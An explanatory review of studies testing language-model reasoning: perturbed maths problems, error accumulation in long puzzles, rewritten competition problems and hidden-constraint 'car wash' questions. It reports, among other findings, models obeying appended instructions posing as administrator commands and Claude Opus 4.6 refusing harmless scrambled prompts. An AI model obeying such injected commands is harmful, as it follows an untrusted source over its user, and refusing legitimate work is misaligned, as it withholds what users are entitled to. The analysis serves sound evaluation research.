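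Barker and colleagues reported much larger losses in accuracy in June. Their system has a language model turn a problem into a formula and keeps it only if it gives the known answer for the original numbers. The system then picks new numbers, mostly small ones, and recalculates the answer. On 732 altered GSM8K problems, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters scored 74%, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 scored 81%, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 88%. All three scored above 96% on two sets of shorter and more regular problems.

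Barker and colleagues count these scores as drops of 26, 19 and 12 points, because they altered only problems that GPT-OSS had answered correctly. Some of those correct answers will have been lucky, and the other two models had not answered all of the problems correctly. Gemma 4 solved just 81% of the original GSM8K problems in the same setup, so much of its apparent drop was probably there before any number changed. That 81% is suspiciously low, given that the older Gemma2-27b scored 90% on GSM8K in Apple's tests. They acknowledge that truncated or unreadable outputs may have counted as errors.

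### Average variants and worst variants

Barker and colleagues call their altered problems attacks, but their system makes one valid variant per problem and doesn't check whether any model fails on it, so the scores are still averages. Searching for numbers that make a model fail could produce very different results for the same model.

Claude Haiku 4.5 got 3.4% of variants wrong with written steps. At that rate, testing all 50 variants of all 100 templates would produce 170 wrong answers and an average accuracy of 96.6%, however the errors were distributed. If they fell at random, the chance that a template had at least one would be 1 − 0.966⁵⁰, or about 82%, so about 82 of the 100 templates would have a variant that the model gets wrong. If the errors clustered, four templates could account for all of them.

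Kutakh's errors are concentrated in particular problems. Every attempt at the flower-bed problem failed, and the code-based methods failed on 9 of 11 variants of a problem about corn and cannoli. Probably far fewer than 82 templates would therefore break in the worst case, but nobody in these studies searched for the worst variants. The average is the better guide to what an ordinary user will get. The worst variant matters more when one wrong answer has serious consequences or when someone else chooses the numbers.

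Researchers can also look beyond the average by making a change gradually stronger. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reports that *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) did this with one kind of numeric change and found drops of up to 51.55%. In August, Golsefid applied seven other kinds of change, at five levels each, to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic without changing the numbers. A model's "collapse point" is the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unchanged problems. For o4-mini, which solved 98% of the unchanged problems, that threshold is an accuracy of about 78%.

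Irrelevant sentences pushed only GPT-4o-mini below its threshold, and did so at the mildest level. The reasoning model o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model phi4-mini stayed above theirs at all five levels. Typing errors caused a collapse only in phi4-mini. Contradictory instructions appended to the problem eventually made all four models fail. However, the strongest of these instructions are written as commands from an administrator, so a model that obeys one is following an untrustworthy source rather than making an arithmetic error.

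All four models did badly on problems with an impossible premise. The three commercial models flagged only 7% to 8% of them and otherwise calculated an answer, while phi4-mini flagged 47%. When a problem left out a number it needed, all four noticed more than 90% of the time. Impossible premises are the fifth level of that family of changes. Golsefid numbers the levels by type, not strength, so the steep fall in average accuracy at level five mostly reflects one kind of question. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models tested, also graded these answers.

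## Reasoning errors that grow with length

A school word problem takes only a few steps, so a small chance of error at each step does little damage. Over hundreds of steps, the damage adds up. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets n steps right in a row with probability

pⁿ

If each step is correct with probability p = 0.99, a hundred steps all succeed 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. If the model also checks its work and catches and corrects nine errors in ten, its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and a hundred steps all succeed 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90% of the time.

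| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The steps in a real chain of thought are not independent. A reasoning model can go back and correct a mistake, which makes long chains more reliable than the formula predicts. But a mistake it misses becomes a premise for later steps.

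Errors can also cluster, which changes how many problems a model solves at the same accuracy per step. Suppose a model works through 100 problems of 100 steps each and gets 99% of all the steps right. If the errors fall at random, it solves about 37 problems. If it makes the same mistake at step 60 of every problem, it solves none. If it misreads one problem and gets every step of that one wrong, it solves the other 99.

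### Multiplication in 2023

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu et al., 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on problems that take many small steps, including long multiplication. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell to near zero as the numbers grew. After fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplications, GPT-3 was almost perfect on the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included the intermediate steps.

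To see where the working went wrong, they drew each calculation as a graph that links every intermediate number to the numbers it came from. In 7 × 49, for example, 7 × 9 = 63, so we write 3 and carry 6. Then 7 × 4 = 28 and 28 + 6 = 34, which gives 343. These are their three kinds of error, with invented slips:

| Error | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 7 × 9 = 73 | Right inputs, wrong calculation |
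| Propagation | 28 + 7 = 35 | Right calculation, but the carry was already wrong |
| Restoration | 28 + 7 = 34 | Wrong calculation that lands on the correct number |

Most of the wrong numbers were usually propagation errors, in which the model carried out a step correctly on an earlier wrong value, rather than local errors, in which the step itself was wrong. Restoration errors, in which the model reaches a correct value from wrong ones, can make faulty working look reliable. When models multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers had at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised many products.

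They also proved a limit on long chains. Let ε be the chance that a correct state goes wrong at the next step, let c be the highest chance that a wrong state comes right again, and let sₙ be the chance that the state is correct after n steps. Then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε) · sₙ₋₁ + c · (1 − sₙ₋₁)

The first term covers chains that were right and stay right, and the second covers chains that recover. When c = 0, this reduces to the simple model. Otherwise, the limit approaches c/(c + ε) as chains get longer. If ε is 0.01, this value is 9% when c is 0.001 and 98% when c is 0.5.

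Dziri and colleagues assume that c is much smaller than ε because a model recovers only by luck, when a wrong input happens to produce the right output. This fairly describes the models of 2023, which wrote their working once and didn't revise it. A model that rereads its working and starts again could have a much higher c, so the proof doesn't show that reasoning models must fail on long problems.

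### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), by Apple researchers, several of whom had also worked on GSM-Symbolic, tested whether reasoning models recover, using four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces in a row swap sides in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle, Blocks World, involves stacking blocks.

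Reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, were tested on puzzles in which a program checked every move. They solved small puzzles but almost none beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. On puzzles that were too large for it, Claude often settled on an early wrong solution and spent the rest of its thinking on it, so it evidently had almost no chance of correcting its errors there. The models also wrote shorter chains of thought as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed.

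The simple model predicts a sudden collapse even though the error rate per move never changes, so a collapse isn't necessarily a sign that something has broken. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate. A language model that solves 95% of five-disk puzzles would solve about 90% with six disks, 81% with seven, 66% with eight, 43% with nine, 18% with ten and 3% with eleven.

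The positions of the errors don't fit a constant error rate, however. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40. A model that made one error every 40 moves on average would solve the five-disk puzzle only 46% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Claude also got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. The error rate seems to depend on the size of the puzzle as well as on the number of moves so far.

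The length at which a model fails also depends on the puzzle. Claude failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would make the failure partly an effect of distribution shift. They had no access to the training data, so the shift is an assumption.

### The replies to Apple

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment largely written by Claude Opus, argues that the design of the tests caused the collapse. At about 10 tokens per move, a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000 tokens, and the models could write at most 64,000. Some models also stopped before reaching the limit, and in one replication a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This is a good objection to the results on the largest puzzles, but an eight-disk solution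 needs only about 2,550 tokens, and neither the token limit nor stopping early explains an illegal move at move 40.

Lawsen's second objection invalidates the results for River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. These puzzles have no solution when the boat holds three people, but Apple's study counted them as failures by the models. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles in a revised version, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They point out that most of the models had already failed at three pairs.

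Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs probably appear in the training data, so writing one is little evidence of reasoning.

The results in "The Illusion of Thinking" fit well with Lawsen's. When the prompt included the algorithm, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size, on both the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. This makes sense if the models already had the algorithm and lost track of the position while carrying it out. Random sampling doesn't explain the errors. DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles with sampling switched off, compared with 18% with it on.

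### What the re-runs found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position where the last one ended. This should have helped if output limits were the problem, but the model still failed consistently at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally without finishing. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models never reached their output limits on puzzles of up to eight disks.

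On solvable versions of River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded even with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The solution takes 197 crossings (1 + 2 × 98), but they follow an easy routine. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, until everyone is over. Each actor stays with their agent throughout, so no crossing can break the rule. The model can evidently handle a long solution when it only has to repeat easy steps. The hardest versions had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, and these have few valid solutions.

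In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy still collapsed as the puzzles grew, but the point of collapse varied widely. On logic problems, most models began to fail at level three, while GPT-5 Pro passed every level up to six. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the Rubik's Cube at level six.

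Utsho and colleagues argue that a model with real algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually, so an abrupt collapse suggests pattern matching. But for the Tower of Hanoi they also use the formula pⁿ, where p is the chance of getting each move right and n is the number of moves. This formula predicts an abrupt collapse for any model that occasionally makes mistakes. They report only a pass or a failure at each level, so the exact thresholds may be partly due to luck.

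Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tackled the error rate directly. They split the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into its 1,048,575 moves and gave each move to separate calls of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but none of the earlier working. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls agree with each other, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right move with probability

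1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At p = 0.99, a million-move run has practically no chance of being perfect without voting. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance to 34%, and a lead of four raises it to 99%. GPT-4.1-mini's error rate was well below 1%, so a lead of three was enough. The system also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were wrong more often and tended to be wrong on the same steps. It solved the whole puzzle without a mistake.

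Voting only works if the right answer is the most common one at every step. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that this holds for the Tower of Hanoi, where o4-mini's error rate on single moves never exceeded 8% with up to 12 disks. On Checkers Jumping, most moves had almost no errors, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time on a few of them. Voting makes errors on such moves more likely if the wrong answers agree. A model that is right 40% of the time would then win a vote that requires a lead of three only 23% of the time. The hard moves also differed between models, so the errors probably come more from the models than from the puzzle.

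One remedy restores some context. When the votes on a move disagree, the system asks for the next eight moves and combines overlapping predictions. A bad move may then lead to a contradiction that the model can detect and correct. With this method, o4-mini solved Checkers Jumping with up to 13 pieces a side (195 moves), compared with 11 (143 moves) when it worked one move at a time.

### Competition problems in disguise

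Few real tasks consist of a thousand near-identical moves. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) instead lengthens ordinary problems, rewriting the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems in 13 ways that a short program can reverse and that leave the numbers, logic and answers unchanged.

| Kind of rewriting | Versions |
|---|---|
| Changed words | Double negatives ("not not prime"); opposites, with a glossary; terms wrapped in symbols, with a glossary |
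| Reversed order | Sentences; words; the letters of each word |
| Two problems mixed together | Line by line; word by word; character by character |
| Text laid out on a grid | Zigzag across several rows; around the edge of a rectangle; back and forth along the rows; down and up the columns |

The prompt tells the model to restore the problem before solving it and gives the decoding rule in plain English, so the model doesn't have to work out how the text was changed. The exception is double negatives, which need no decoding rule.

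GPT-5.4 lost only 3% of its accuracy on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. The five open-weight models did much worse, losing up to 54% on average and failing completely on some rewritings. Nvidia's Nemotron-7B lost 53% and Qwen3-30B lost 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer prompts with scrambled characters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook these for attempts to hide forbidden instructions. A refusal is neither stylistic replication nor a reasoning error, so this figure does not measure Claude's reasoning.

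Decoding adds a long mechanical task before the mathematics starts. If a model copies a 400-character problem with 99.9% accuracy per character, the copy is perfect only 67% of the time. The model may still recognise an ordinary word with a wrong letter, but a wrong digit changes the problem.

Scattered characters are especially hard for a model that reads text in tokens. Qwen3 and a version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved no problems when the rewriting mixed two problems character by character or wrote the text in a zigzag. Direction also mattered on the 2024 problems, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows and 65% when it ran down and up the columns. Qwen3 scored 16% and about 1%, respectively.

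Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfitted to standard formatting. The test can't establish this, because when a model fails to decode a problem, the test doesn't measure whether it could solve it. Some of the loss also comes from the benchmark's limit of 32,000 tokens per answer, since answers that reach the limit count as wrong. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on the rectangle version and solved none of the problems, so many of its attempts probably reached the limit. The limit explains less of Qwen3's failure on the columns, where its answers averaged 13,000 tokens.

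### Several problems in one context

To separate the effect of length from the difficulty of decoding, Golikov and colleagues put several ordinary, unrelated problems in one prompt, asked the model to solve them all, and scored only the last. The problems share no facts, so a mistake in one can't carry over to the next. If errors only accumulated from step to step, the model would solve the last problem as accurately as when it is given alone.

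All five open-weight models, which had 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem when they had solved others first. The commercial models declined less, although the researchers tested them with only four problems because of the cost. At least for the open models, a long context seems to make each step less accurate, as well as adding more steps where errors can occur.

The proposed cause is attention. When a language model produces a token, each of its attention heads distributes a total weight of 1 over the text so far, which determines how much each earlier token contributes. If A(t, j) is the weight that token t gives to token j, the share that goes to a region R of the text is

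μ_R(t) = Σ A(t, j), summed over all j in R

Golikov and colleagues had three open models each solve three problems and then a fourth, and measured the models' attention during the last solution. In the middle and later layers, 10% to 16.5% of the attention went to the earlier problems and their solutions, averaged over all heads and all tokens of the last solution.

That is evidence of some interference, but the amount of attention is small. If the four solutions are about equally long, the first three make up at least three quarters of the problem text at any point in the last solution, so the models mostly ignored them. The measure would be more convincing if it were higher for wrong answers than for right ones, but the researchers don't report that comparison. Earlier problems can also hurt the last one by using up tokens, since some answers reached the 128,000-token limit and counted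 as wrong.

Golikov and colleagues propose that future models should clear their intermediate work between parts of a task. The million-move Hanoi system already does this outside the model, by starting a new model call for every move.

### Long proofs and outside checks

Some very long chains of AI reasoning have held up. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's post that month, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP had been an open problem since the late 1970s. The proofs show that, over ordinary numbers, no method can compute the permanent of a matrix with only polynomially many additions and multiplications, although such methods exist for the determinant, a close relative of the permanent.

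One invalid step can invalidate a proof, so these results, like the error-free million-move Hanoi run, are strong evidence that the decay in pⁿ does not set an upper limit on what AI systems can do. The proofs don't provide a failure rate, because published proofs include only successful attempts.

Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. This is a stronger check than voting or self-review, which rely on the model that made the mistake. If the model makes the same error every time, voting will not catch it, but Lean will reject the step.

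Checking each step also makes long chains of reasoning more practical. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right and has to write 1,000 of them. Without a checker, about one attempt in 23,000 contains no errors, and it is hard to tell which one. If a checker rejects each bad step as soon as it appears, the model can rewrite that step and needs about 1,010 steps in total.

Lean checks whether each step in a proof is valid, but the model still has to find steps that lead to the conclusion. The two copies of Gemini that moved disks back and forth made only legal moves, and a model can similarly fill pages with valid algebra without getting closer to a proof.

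Someone also has to check that the formal statement matches the question. This is usually much quicker than checking a proof, but stylistic replication can cause errors in the formal statement too. If a model translated the altered bat-and-ball puzzle into the equation for the famous one, Lean would accept a valid proof that the ball costs 5 cents, even though this answers the original puzzle.

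## Telling the failures apart with paired and reworded questions

Everyday questions have no checker like Lean, so evaluators often write questions with a hidden catch and count the correct answers. A correct answer is limited evidence that the model reasoned, because habit can produce the same answer just as easily.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a social media user asked four chat assistants about a trip to a car wash 50 metres away. The user wanted to wash a car and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash.

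Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* then put the question to those models through Opper, a company that sells access to models from many developers. When each model answered once, 42 said to walk. In ten further calls per model, five models always said to drive and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people who saw the same two options, 71.5% chose to drive, so the question also misled more than a quarter of them.

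The models that said to walk mostly argued that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. This is stylistic replication, because the models gave the usual answer to a familiar kind of question. That answer is sound for most errands but not for this one. It is also a reasoning error, since walking doesn't achieve the user's goal, although a reader can't point to a line where a calculation goes wrong.

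The correct answers are harder to interpret. Perplexity's Sonar said to drive in the single-call test, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten repeats it gave the same argument but concluded every time that the user should walk. A model might also answer "drive" as the safer choice, because a driver can do nearly any errand that a walker can.

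A model may also answer correctly from memory. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky said the question no longer works as a challenge because models have learned it from Reddit. On a page where Opper collects models' votes on the same question, Sonar Pro chose to drive and mentioned the "AI car wash test" in its explanation. Sonar Pro searches the web as it answers, so it may have looked the test up, but a model without search could recognize the test from its training data.

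### Asking the question again without the catch

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separate reasoning from habit by pairing each question with a version that removes the hidden requirement. If the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, walking 50 metres makes sense. A model that answered "drive" because the car had to be there should now answer "walk", while one that answered out of caution, or because it had memorised the viral question, will probably repeat "drive".

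They call the unstated requirement a hidden constraint, and the action that respects it (here, driving) the constraint-heavy action. A model can respond to a pair in four ways:

| Wash the car | Buy a gift card | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Walk | Selective: the answer follows the constraint |
| Drive | Drive | Over-activation: the model applies the constraint where it doesn't hold |
| Walk | Walk | Under-activation: the model misses the constraint |
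| Walk | Drive | Reversed |

A test that contains only the car-washing version gives the same mark to a selective model and to one that always says "drive". To tell them apart, let p_A be the probability that the model picks the constraint-heavy action when the constraint applies, and p_R the probability that it picks the same action after an edit removes the constraint. Selectivity is

S = p_A − p_R

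A perfectly selective model has p_A = 1 and p_R = 0, so S = 1. A model that always says "drive" has p_A = p_R = 1, so S = 0, even though it scores 100% on the ordinary test. To put selectivity on the same scale as accuracy, Li and colleagues average the accuracy on the two versions, which gives

balanced accuracy = (p_A + (1 − p_R)) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

GPT-5.4 chose the constraint-heavy action 92% of the time when the constraint applied and 31% of the time when it didn't. Its selectivity is therefore 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, and its balanced accuracy is 1.61 / 2 = 0.805, which is 0.115 lower than its ordinary accuracy of 0.92. Ordinary accuracy exceeds balanced accuracy by half the difference between the over-activation rate (here 0.31) and the rate of missed constraints (0.08), so it overstates the performance of any model that over-activates more often than it misses constraints.

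Selectivity treats the two errors as equally bad, but one may be worse for the user. Driving 50 metres for a gift card wastes a little fuel, while walking to get a car washed means going home to fetch it. A cautious model may therefore give better advice than its selectivity suggests. Selectivity is still the right measure of whether the answer depends on the constraint at all.

### Ten models on 100 pairs

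Paired questions work only if the two versions differ only in the feature being tested. In an earlier set of 500 prompts, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), the versions differed in length by 10 words on average. Li and colleagues checked 100 of its pairs and found only 4 close enough to count as minimal pairs. In the rest, a change in a model's answer could come from any of the other edits.

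They built a stricter set, CORE-100, in which the versions of each scenario differ by a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp when the choice depends on whether the user can carry it. Five people judged each version, and a scenario qualified only if at least four agreed on the better action in every version. Two more people compared the versions side by side to confirm that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidates, 100 qualified.

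Each model answered each question seven times by choosing between two labelled options. These are some of the results:

| Model | Constraint applies (p_A) | Constraint removed (p_R) | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
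| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

Claude Opus 4.6 came first on ordinary accuracy, with a perfect score, but fourth on paired scoring. It applied the constraint to both versions of 19 scenarios and never consistently missed one. The exact ranking near the top is uncertain because the 95% intervals for selectivity overlap, running from 0.74 to 0.89 for Claude and from 0.82 to 0.92 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It is clearer that ordinary accuracy overstated the performance of all ten models, by between 0.04 and 0.11, because each over-applied constraints more often than it missed them.

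Claude Opus 4.6 over-applied constraints here and also looked for tricks that weren't there in the altered riddles of *The Riddle Riddle*, but the two errors may not come from one general habit of expecting a catch. Gemini 3.1 Pro over-applied constraints almost as often, yet handled those riddles far better.

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, whose selectivity was 0.867. The human score is optimistic, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because the same ratings were used to choose the test scenarios. Scenarios that raters disagreed about were left out, which removed much of the raters' inconsistency from the score. New raters would probably score lower.

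The missed constraints were mostly of the car-wash type, in which an object has to be at the destination. On those 16 scenarios, the ten models chose the right action 73% of the time when the constraint applied, compared with 92% to almost 100% on the other types. GPT-5.4 did so 47% of the time. When the user wanted new tyres put on a car at a shop across the street, the models said to drive only 46% of the time on average. So many models still fail on questions like the viral one, even if they have learned to answer that one. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 16 scenarios right.

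Stating the constraint helped the models that tended to miss it. Llama 4 Scout scored 16 points higher when the prompt included a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" than when it included an equally long clause about the couch's grey cover. Irrelevant clauses like the one about the cover changed no model's accuracy by more than about two points. Irrelevant clauses in school word problems lowered accuracy far more, perhaps because they contained numbers that a model could use in the calculation.

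### Changing the distance

Li and colleagues also tested how a model weighs the constraint against the misleading cue. For seven open-weight models, they varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 km and measured

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

which is positive when the model prefers walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where the distance should decide the answer. If the need for the car settled the matter, s would be negative for the car wash at every distance.

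In all seven models, s fell with distance in nearly the same way for the car wash as for coffee, with a correlation of at least 0.80 between the two curves. The car-wash curve was just lower, by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 depending on the model.

For example, Qwen3-32B's score at 10 metres was +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash, so it still favoured walking to the car wash by odds of about 134 to 1 (e^4.9). It first preferred driving at 2 km for the car wash and at 5 km for coffee. Needing the car had roughly the same effect as making the trip longer.

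GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the only one that preferred driving in all six phrasings of the car-wash question. Its curve had the same shape as the others, but its preference for walking was weak to begin with. For coffee 10 metres away, its score was only +0.9, which means it gave driving a probability of about 29%, counting only the two answers. A small shift from the constraint was therefore enough to make "drive" the favourite at every distance.

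In the sweep, the researchers read the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly, without having the models write out any reasoning, so the preference they measured can differ from what a model would write. GPT-OSS-120B passed the sweep, but it answered "drive" in only one of Wunderlich's ten calls and chose the right action in 48% of its answers on CORE-100's car-wash-type scenarios.

There is some evidence that cues also affect written answers. HOB includes 19 scenarios, each with strong, medium and weak versions of the cue, such as a car wash 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. The correct action is the same in all three versions, but average accuracy across 14 models rose from 70.0% with the strong cue to 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak cue.

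### Prompts that raise accuracy without raising selectivity

Researchers who test a fix only on questions with a catch can't tell better reasoning from more caution. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the car-wash question from 0% to 85% with a prompt that made it set out the situation, task, action and result. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a perfect score over 100 trials when the prompt contained only this structure, but scored 0% and 30% when the structure was part of two versions of a longer prompt written for a product.

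Both studies used only the question to which "drive" is correct, so a prompt that made the model say "drive" to everything would have scored just as well. In the follow-up's 100 successful trials, every answer mentioned that the car had to be there, which makes it less likely that the model was saying "drive" regardless of the question. We still don't know what it would have said about a gift card.

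Li and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt on four models and scored them on both versions of each pair. One kind told the model to list the conditions necessary for the goal before answering. On HOB, this raised the share of questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose by only 0.4 points when the constraint applied, and it over-applied constraints 4.9 points more often, so its selectivity fell by 0.044.

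The fall was not statistically significant after correction for the study's 12 comparisons. On HOB, GPT-5.4 improved both on questions with the constraint (71.8% to 82.4%) and on the rewritten ones without it (58.9% to 70.9%), so the gain did not come simply from more caution. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which difference between the two tests explains the conflicting results. HOB used free-text answers graded by another model, while CORE-100 offered two options, and GPT-5.4 already had little room to improve on CORE-100's constraint questions.

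Llama 4 Scout's total is more misleading. With the same prompt, its overall HOB score rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but its accuracy on questions with a constraint fell from 66.9% to 57.0%, so the whole gain came from questions without one. Anyone looking only at the total would have concluded that the prompt helped the model notice constraints.

Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model reliably increased selectivity. DeepSeek R1 gained 0.041 when it had to break the goal into steps. A fourth prompt told models to imagine that the most prominent place or resource was missing. It cut R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, presumably because it made R1 assume a problem in every question.

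Grading can create the same false impression. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers from CORE-100, once with a note describing the constraint and once with only the question and the correct answer. With the note, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the constraint-free questions as wrong. Without the note, all 480 grades matched those of a simple program that read off the chosen option.

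*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested the same four prompts on an earlier set of 100 scenarios and found that accuracy on the constraint-free versions fell by roughly 40 points on average. On CORE-100, most of the changes were under five points. The grading might help explain the gap, but the scenarios and models also differed.

A larger benchmark from July has a similar limitation. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that can't succeed, such as lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, and added numbers that could prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use because Wu and colleagues kept the requests that had made a strong model fail. Telling two of the models to check feasibility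 before answering raised their scores substantially, but the test contained no ordinary requests, so it can't show whether the prompts also made the models reject possible tasks.

Wu and colleagues also report that models often notice a trap and go along with it anyway, in 53.1% of the cases counted for Claude Opus 4.7 and 86.2% for GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model. That count leaves out answers in which the model noticed the trap and declined. If those answers are included, using the paper's other rates, the shares fall to about 17% and 56%. Both models still have the problem, GLM-5.1 especially, but for Claude it is much smaller than the published figure suggests.

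### Changing the wording and keeping the answer

A minimal pair is two questions with nearly the same wording but different correct answers. The opposite test rewords a question heavily without changing its correct answer. A model that understands the question should change its answer in the first test and keep it in the second. The five prompt conditions in the grammar experiments included both tests, using antonyms that should change the answer and paraphrases that should not.

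Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, apply the opposite test to eight existing benchmarks. They make four kinds of change:

- Word-level changes, such as typos, missing small words, or stray spaces.
- Padding, which adds five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the question.
- Added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase.
- Paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote.

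The researchers did not add typos to equations. They also checked the word-level changes most likely to alter a question. People judged a sample, and a language model judged 2,400 cases and found that 99.8% kept everything needed to answer. The few failures included splitting the phrase "greater than", which can change the logic of a question.

### How much of the variation comes from the wording

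A model can get a question wrong because the question is hard for it or because of how someone phrased it. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by splitting the variance in a model's results. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

Var(Y) = variance between questions of their average scores + average variance within each question across its wordings

The item part covers differences between questions, and the prompt part covers differences within a question. The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total.

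Suppose that a model answers two questions, each in four wordings:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Question B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The overall average is 0.75, and each question's average differs from it by 0.25, so the item part is 0.25² = 0.0625. The prompt part is the average of 0 and 0.25, which is 0.125. The total is 0.1875, of which wording accounts for 0.125 / 0.1875, or two thirds.

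Romanou and colleagues found that the wording accounted for about half of the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. This share, the brittleness score, describes where a model's mistakes come from, not how often the wording matters. Suppose a model answers 99 questions correctly in every wording and one question correctly in half of them. It is right 99.5% of the time, but its brittleness score is about 50%. A model that always fails half of the questions and always solves the rest has a score of 0. The score should therefore be read alongside the model's accuracy.

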